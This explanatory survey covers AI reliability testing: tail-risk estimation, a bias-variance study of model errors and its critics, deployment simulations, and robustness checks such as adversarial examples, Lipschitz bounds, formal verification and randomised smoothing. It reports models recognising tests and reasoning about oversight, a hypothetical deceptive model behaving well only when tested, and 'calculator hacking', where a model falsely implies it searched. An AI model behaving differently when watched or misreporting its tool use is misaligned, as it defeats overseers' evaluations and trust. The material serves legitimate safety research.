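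These forecasts extended test results to at most about 1,000 times as many queries, but the step from a safety test to billions of daily queries is far larger. The ten highest scores also vary from one test set to the next, and a line through them can't reveal kinds of query that the test never included. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt to the model.

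Another method, importance sampling, makes rare answers common and then corrects for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an unsafe version of a model and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give it, the original's estimated probability of giving it is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing such an answer. Each estimate applies to one query, so a tester still has to choose queries that represent real use.

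### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeated runs can also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians normally use the bias-variance decomposition to compare models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one trained model the same question repeatedly. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total error, summed over all questions.

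The calculation is easiest to follow with the Brier score, one of three versions they tried. Each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the score is the squared distance between that list and the one for the correct answer. The table shows three models answering a question where A is correct and B is wrong.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
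|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A in 40%, B in 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A in 90%, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA, SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software faults, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For MMLU and GPQA, they ran each question three times with each of ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some prompt sensitivity as well as random sampling.

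Hägele and colleagues found that, across all the tasks and models, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so for GPQA and SWE-bench the researchers compared runs of the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same.

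**Model size.** Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Reasoning length was a better predictor of this inconsistency than model size.

Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The models used greedy decoding, so the variance was across runs from different starting points, not across repeated runs from the same one.

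Ensembling, which means averaging several answers, reduces variance. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged their probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that chooses A in 40% of runs, groups of 16 would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.03, but the error would fall only from 1.2 to 0.75. The averaged answer would also favour B, the wrong answer, in most groups, so ensembling would make the mistake more regular. Ensembling is also hard to use for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

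### Criticism of error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One objection is to the paper's definition of incoherence, which does not indicate how capable or dangerous a model is. A model with a tiny error that is nearly all variance counts as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent.

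The arithmetic supports this objection. With two possible answers, the error-incoherence of a single question under the Brier score is 1 minus the error rate. If a model's error rate on a question falls from 60% to 10%, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 40% to 90%, even though its behaviour has become more reliable. This could explain part of the increase in incoherence with model size on the hardest questions, where accuracy also improved fastest. It doesn't explain why errors became more consistent on easy questions. That may have happened because the few remaining errors were on questions the larger models always got wrong.

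The same ratio can also make systematic error look less important than it is. Suppose a new model cuts total error from 0.20 to 0.02, and a quarter of the error is systematic in both models. Systematic error has fallen tenfold, but if people use the new model a hundred times as much, they will meet ten times as many systematic failures, which voting over repeated runs would not remove. A useful report of a model's errors therefore gives the size of each part as well as the ratio.

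RobertM also argues that the paper stresses the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments size made no difference or made errors more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the balance depends on how one weights the experiments, and that greater intelligence at least does not reliably make errors more consistent. Two of the three settings cited in the reply are weak evidence about language models: the artificial task, and a survey in which 15 people supplied or ranked a list of animals, people, organisations and AI systems. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which is fair.

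Another co-author, replying to RobertM, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

The finding about reasoning length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options seem justified than a short one. If so, the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues' data can't rule this out. The data do count against the idea that length alone makes errors less consistent, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised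 reasoning budgets. An unusually long run may instead indicate that the model is undecided. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the error-incoherence measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Length is still a useful warning that another run might give a different answer.

RobertM objects that the paper largely ignores deceptive models, which hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. This bias would appear in testing only if the model also produced the outcome there. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would show neither bias nor variance in testing, no matter how many times it was run.

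### When use differs from the test

More runs make an estimate more precise, but only for the conditions of the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of test runs and 2% of ordinary conversations. After 100,000 test runs, the estimate would be 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 points, but it would understate the rate in ordinary conversations by a factor of 20. Detecting such a difference requires comparing results under different conditions.

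Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison with real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

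The simulations were better at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common than at predicting its exact rate. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulations were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the simulations were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

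The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A bigger simulation with the same software would have made the prediction more precise but not corrected it.

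#### Recognising a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked it to classify each as a test or a real conversation. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. The tests covered safety, science, mathematics and programming, and included two that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Most of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

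A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. A second measurement therefore used automatic monitors to check whether GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in the reasoning it wrote while it worked.

| Share of records | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that states it is being tested | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% |
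| Reasoning about how its work is overseen or graded | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 62–76% |

The monitors also judged that these thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in safety tests than in simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the model can detect a difference between the tests and real use. It doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. The monitors can also miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has.

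#### Unfamiliar inputs

Using real conversations does more to keep models from recognising a test than to show how they will handle unfamiliar inputs, because the conversations come from the past. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to a factor of 2.44 with the older ones. The simulation with older conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, so outside researchers can learn something from public data. For many kinds of misbehaviour, rates also varied more after a model's release than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

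Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the tools' results depend on files and services that change. A new model can't safely act on live systems during a test, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then gave a third model one real and one simulated record and asked it to pick the real one. With only a basic simulation, it chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also use the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

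Even a perfect simulation would miss some failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If a new model gains an ability that users of the old one never had, such as controlling a new kind of tool, the old conversations may contain no request that would trigger the resulting failures. Williams and colleagues point out that extra sampling of risky conversations would not solve this second problem, so developers also need tests designed for such cases.

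## How small input changes can be checked, and what the checks guarantee

To check that small input changes do no harm, a tester first has to define what counts as small and as harm. For an image classifier, a small change might be any change below a certain total size, and harm might be any switch to another class. The checks range from a measurement at a single input, which guarantees nothing about larger changes, to a mathematical proof that covers every allowed change. So far, useful proofs exist mainly for small networks and for classifiers that take a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input.

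### Measuring sensitivity at one input

The check that needs the least computation calculates the Jacobian or the finite-time Lyapunov exponent at one input. Both describe the effect of vanishingly small changes only, so dividing the logit margin by the rate at which it falls as the input changes gives a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

The estimate fails if that rate changes along the way. Suppose the margin is 0.6 and initially falls by 1 per unit of distance, so the estimate puts the boundary 0.6 away. If the rate jumps to 100 after a distance of 0.01, the decision flips at about 0.016. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, warn that small gradients can make a network seem more secure than it is. Defensive distillation, an early defence, hid a network's gradients, but researchers still found changes that fooled it.

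Training can also lower the exponents directly. The method in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, from February 2026, penalises large exponents in networks that replace separate layers with a differential equation. It was tested on separating two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Penalising exponents over the whole passage through the network lowered them almost everywhere, but the decision boundary hardly moved because the output layer compensated. Exponents can therefore fall without any gain in robustness. Penalising only the first fifth of the passage worked better. It kept the accuracy and widened the band of low confidence between the classes, which could make harmful changes easier to detect. Neither version guarantees a safe distance around an input.

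### Random variants and adversarial examples

Testing random variants requires a rule for generating them, such as adding noise to every pixel or typos to a sentence. The test estimates how often variants of that kind cause a failure. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. But even when the failure rate is tiny, there can be a harmful change very close to the original input.

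In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and always found one that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, fooled two small networks on every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same networks, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4–5% of images. With noise of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still at least 51%.

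The number of dimensions explains much of this difference. Each image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.06 per pixel has a total length of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies 1.7 away in one direction. Random noise of the same total length spreads over all 784 directions, so it typically moves the image only 0.06 towards or away from the boundary. The chance of it moving the image the full 1.7 is about 10⁻¹⁷², so random testing would almost certainly miss the failure. Real boundaries are curved and closer to some images than others, so noise causes more errors than this calculation predicts, but the direction of a change still matters far more than its size.

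Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the input space. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead attributes them to networks behaving too much like linear functions. In a linear classifier, many tiny changes can add up. If all n weights have the same size w, shifting every pixel by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by nεw, whereas random shifts of the same size typically change it by √n εw. With 784 pixels, the harmful shift has 28 times the effect, and the ratio grows with the image's resolution. The earlier measurements fit this explanation, because a purely linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers.

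Adversarial examples also carry over between networks. A network of a different size, trained on the same images, misclassified 26% of the examples made for the first network. A network trained on entirely different images misclassified 6%. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, these figures rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. The directions of change that cause errors therefore depend partly on the task, and keeping a network's weights secret gives only limited protection.

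### Searching for the worst change

A worst-case search looks for an input change that makes a network fail, usually by following gradients, within set limits on the size of the change and the amount of computing. Any failure it finds is conclusive, because anyone can run the altered input and check. If it finds nothing, the tester knows only that this method found no failure within those limits. Researchers can also train a network on the failures they find, but the network may then resist only the search method that produced them. Many published defences have failed in this way. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite a review that found many defences accepted at one 2018 conference did not adequately protect networks.

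An annual competition for verification programs gives a rough idea of how much easier it is to find a failure than to rule one out. Each program receives a network and a property, and tries either to prove the property or to find a counterexample. One deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, combines a gradient search with a quick proof method. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that it found 85% as many counterexamples as the winning program but only 27% as many proofs. One set of problems in the competition contains hidden counterexamples that standard gradient searches are unlikely to find.

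Better search methods cannot close this gap completely because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant sensitivities in a network that no efficient test can find.

### Trying every allowed edit

If the list of allowed changes is finite, a tester can try them all, which gives a conclusive result for every change on the list. This method suits text better than images because text consists of separate words. But the list quickly becomes too long to test in full. The table assumes a prompt of 100 words, 20 acceptable substitutes for each word, and a system that tests 100 variants per second.

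| Words replaced | Number of variants | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | about 2 million | 5.5 hours |
| 3 | about 1.3 billion | 150 days |
| Any number | about 10¹³² | far longer than the age of the universe |

The result holds only for the tested setup. One run per variant is enough only if the model's answers are exactly repeatable. The list also has to contain every edit that matters, and adding typos or changes in word order would make it much longer.

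### Proof from a limit on stretching

A proof can cover infinitely many changes at once. One method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of input:

‖F(x + ε) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖ε‖

Here F(x) is the list of logits for input x, ε is a change to the input, and the double bars stand for length. Suppose the network chooses class a with a logit margin m over its nearest rival, class b. If the logits change by δ, the margin shrinks fastest when all of the change goes into lowering a's logit and raising b's by the same amount. Each then moves by ‖δ‖/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2‖δ‖. Since ‖δ‖ is at most L‖ε‖, the decision cannot change while √2 L‖ε‖ is smaller than m. This gives the certified radius, a distance within which the decision provably stays the same:

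r = m / (√2 L)

With a margin of 0.6 and an L of 1,000, the radius is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. With an L of 5 × 10¹³, it is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small for the proof to be useful, since the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 is millions of times larger. The first L matches the stretch of the language model Pythia-160M as a whole, and the second matches the product of its layers' largest stretches, though neither was measured on enough inputs to be a valid limit.

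The product is easy to calculate but usually far too large. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit for each layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and these limits multiply to about 800,000. They point out that a small limit rules out harmful changes, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is efficient in every case.

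Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much the calculation overestimates the stretch. In a small image network with ordinary training, their limit was about 40 times the largest stretch they could find. Their combined estimates put the smallest harmful change they found at about 80 times the certified radius. To reduce this gap, they trained networks to have a margin of at least √2 Lc, where c is the radius the user wants to certify. If c is too large, the best solution is a useless network that is perfectly robust only because it gives every input the same answer.

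### Attention and enforced limits

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant at all if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. A simple case has one number per token instead of a vector, with tokens 0, c and −c. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is their average, which is 0. A tiny change to the first token shifts its attention towards one of the others, and the output moves by

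(2c² + 1)/3

times that change. The factor is 67 when c is 10 and about 6,700 when c is 100, so no single limit holds for every c.

This matters less in practice because, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, a model has a finite set of possible inputs, so their size is limited. For token vectors of limited length, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the Lipschitz constant of attention grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that has a Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. The harder problem is that the bound for a complete transformer is usually far too large to be useful.

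In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the limit from growing too large by restricting how much every weight matrix could stretch its input throughout training. They also removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention scores and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of the layer's input and output. The table shows how often models with 145 million weights correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

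| Enforced Lipschitz limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

A limit of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as much training text, and its limit is too high to guarantee anything. The largest value inside this model on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the real stretching is probably far smaller than the limit. A tighter calculation might therefore give a much lower limit for the same model.

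Limiting sensitivity reduced accuracy less on easier tasks. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a limit below 2. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a simple network with a limit of 15 reached 45% accuracy, the same as one with a limit of about 7,600. The network with the lower limit also lost accuracy more slowly as the researchers increased the size of harmful changes to the photographs.

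Even the limit of 10 cannot be used directly in the formula for the certified radius, because Newhouse and colleagues measure differences by their typical size per entry, not by their total length. A language model has tens of thousands of logits, so one logit can change a lot while the typical change remains small.

### Following a whole range of inputs

Formal verification usually gives tighter results than a single Lipschitz constant because it examines only the relevant inputs. A verification program takes a network, a range of inputs and a required property, and calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can reach over that range.

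A network with two ReLU neurons can calculate ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, a program might first bound each neuron separately. Each neuron can reach 1, so this shows only that the sum is at most 2. If the program splits the range at zero, one neuron is always off in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. This method is called branch and bound. Its weakness is that each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases.

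The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place program, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

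The 94% success rate applies to the competition's problems and may not hold for networks in use. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons and five inputs. Its image transformers have two or three layers, about 70,000 weights and an accuracy of about 60%, and their problems allow each pixel to change by only one brightness level out of 255. The largest network has 138 million weights, but some of its problems change only one pixel. The success rate also depends on the choice of problems, because some proposers removed easy cases and others built artificial ones.

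Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take too long to check. One competitor ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the attempts ran out of time. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, a wider network was more accurate than a standard one (85% against 84%). When the photographs could change by up to two brightness levels, α,β-CROWN proved that the wider network stayed correct on 60% of them and the standard network on 66%. However, it ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wider network and 7% for the standard one, so the wider network could still be the more robust of the two.

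Verification programs also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect or unsupported results from eight of the 13 programs, including one from the winner. A program with a known bug produced most of them. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding could change a decision that was proved safe. The organisers want every program to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

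### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common class as the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer cannot change within a radius of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning class. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up class receives all of the remaining 1 − p. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.58.

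The proof is based on the network whose majority answer is easiest to change, among those that give class A to 99% of the noisy copies. This network has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For 1% of the noisy copies to fall on the far side, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the input. Class A therefore keeps its majority until a change of length 2.33σ moves the input to the boundary. In any other network with the same 99%, class A keeps its majority for changes at least up to that length.

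Smoothing can also be seen as creating a function with a known Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite later work showing that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit change of input. With σ = 0.25, the constant is 4, so if Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 at some input, it stays above zero within a distance of 0.58 from that input, however sensitive the original network is.

A radius of 0.58 allows one pixel to change by about 148 brightness levels out of 255. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet photograph, each value can change by less than half a level. The table shows the results for smoothed classifiers on ImageNet.

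| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified to at least this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise. It also requires more noisy copies, because the program can only estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, this procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

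The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so it does not protect a service that runs the original network once per input. Voting with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the vote was too close to give an answer 12% of the time.

### Certificates for text

For text, a program can hide random words instead of adding noise. Suppose it hides each word with 90% probability, and a classifier assigns 70% of the resulting texts to class A. If someone replaces one word, the change is visible in only 10% of the texts, so class A still receives at least 60%. If someone replaces two words, at least one of them is visible in 19% of the texts, so class A still receives at least 51%. The majority answer therefore cannot change, whichever two words are replaced and whatever replaces them. The disadvantage is that the classifier must work with about a tenth of the text.

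Among the variations on randomized smoothing, *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words and replaces them with others of similar meaning, while *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions. These methods certify a choice between classes, not generated text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies this as one of two obstacles to smoothing generative models. The other is that smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, each of which would require a complete answer. The paper extends smoothing to models that answer questions about images, but its guarantee covers changes to the image, not to the text.

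Formal verification can also cover many rewordings at once. In safeNLP, a set of problems in the 2026 competition, one filter recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and another recognises medical questions. The designers generated variants of each sentence by altering letters and words, and by having a language model rewrite whole sentences. A separate model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers took the smallest box containing the results. The verification program must prove that a small network with 128 hidden neurons gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

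The box only approximates the set of all sentences with this meaning. It can include points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning. A good paraphrase may fall outside it if neither the rules nor the language model produced that paraphrase. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the model that calculates them.

### Who decides which edits preserve meaning

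Every check on text depends on a decision about which edits should make no difference. In safeNLP, that decision comes from editing rules and a language model. In the Brittlebench tests of altered questions, an AI judge and human experts checked samples. For images, researchers usually limit pixel changes and assume that changes within the limit cannot turn one object into another. This assumption is reasonable for tiny changes, but text has no equally simple measure.

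A one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" should lead to different advice, so a certificate that the output stays the same under every one-word replacement would guarantee a mistake on one of them. Restricting the edits to similar words doesn't fully solve this. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are two names for the same drug, but an automatic measure of similarity might also accept "ibuprofen", a different drug with different risks. People who know the subject therefore need to choose the acceptable edits, and if they choose wrongly, a mathematically correct proof will still certify the wrong behaviour.
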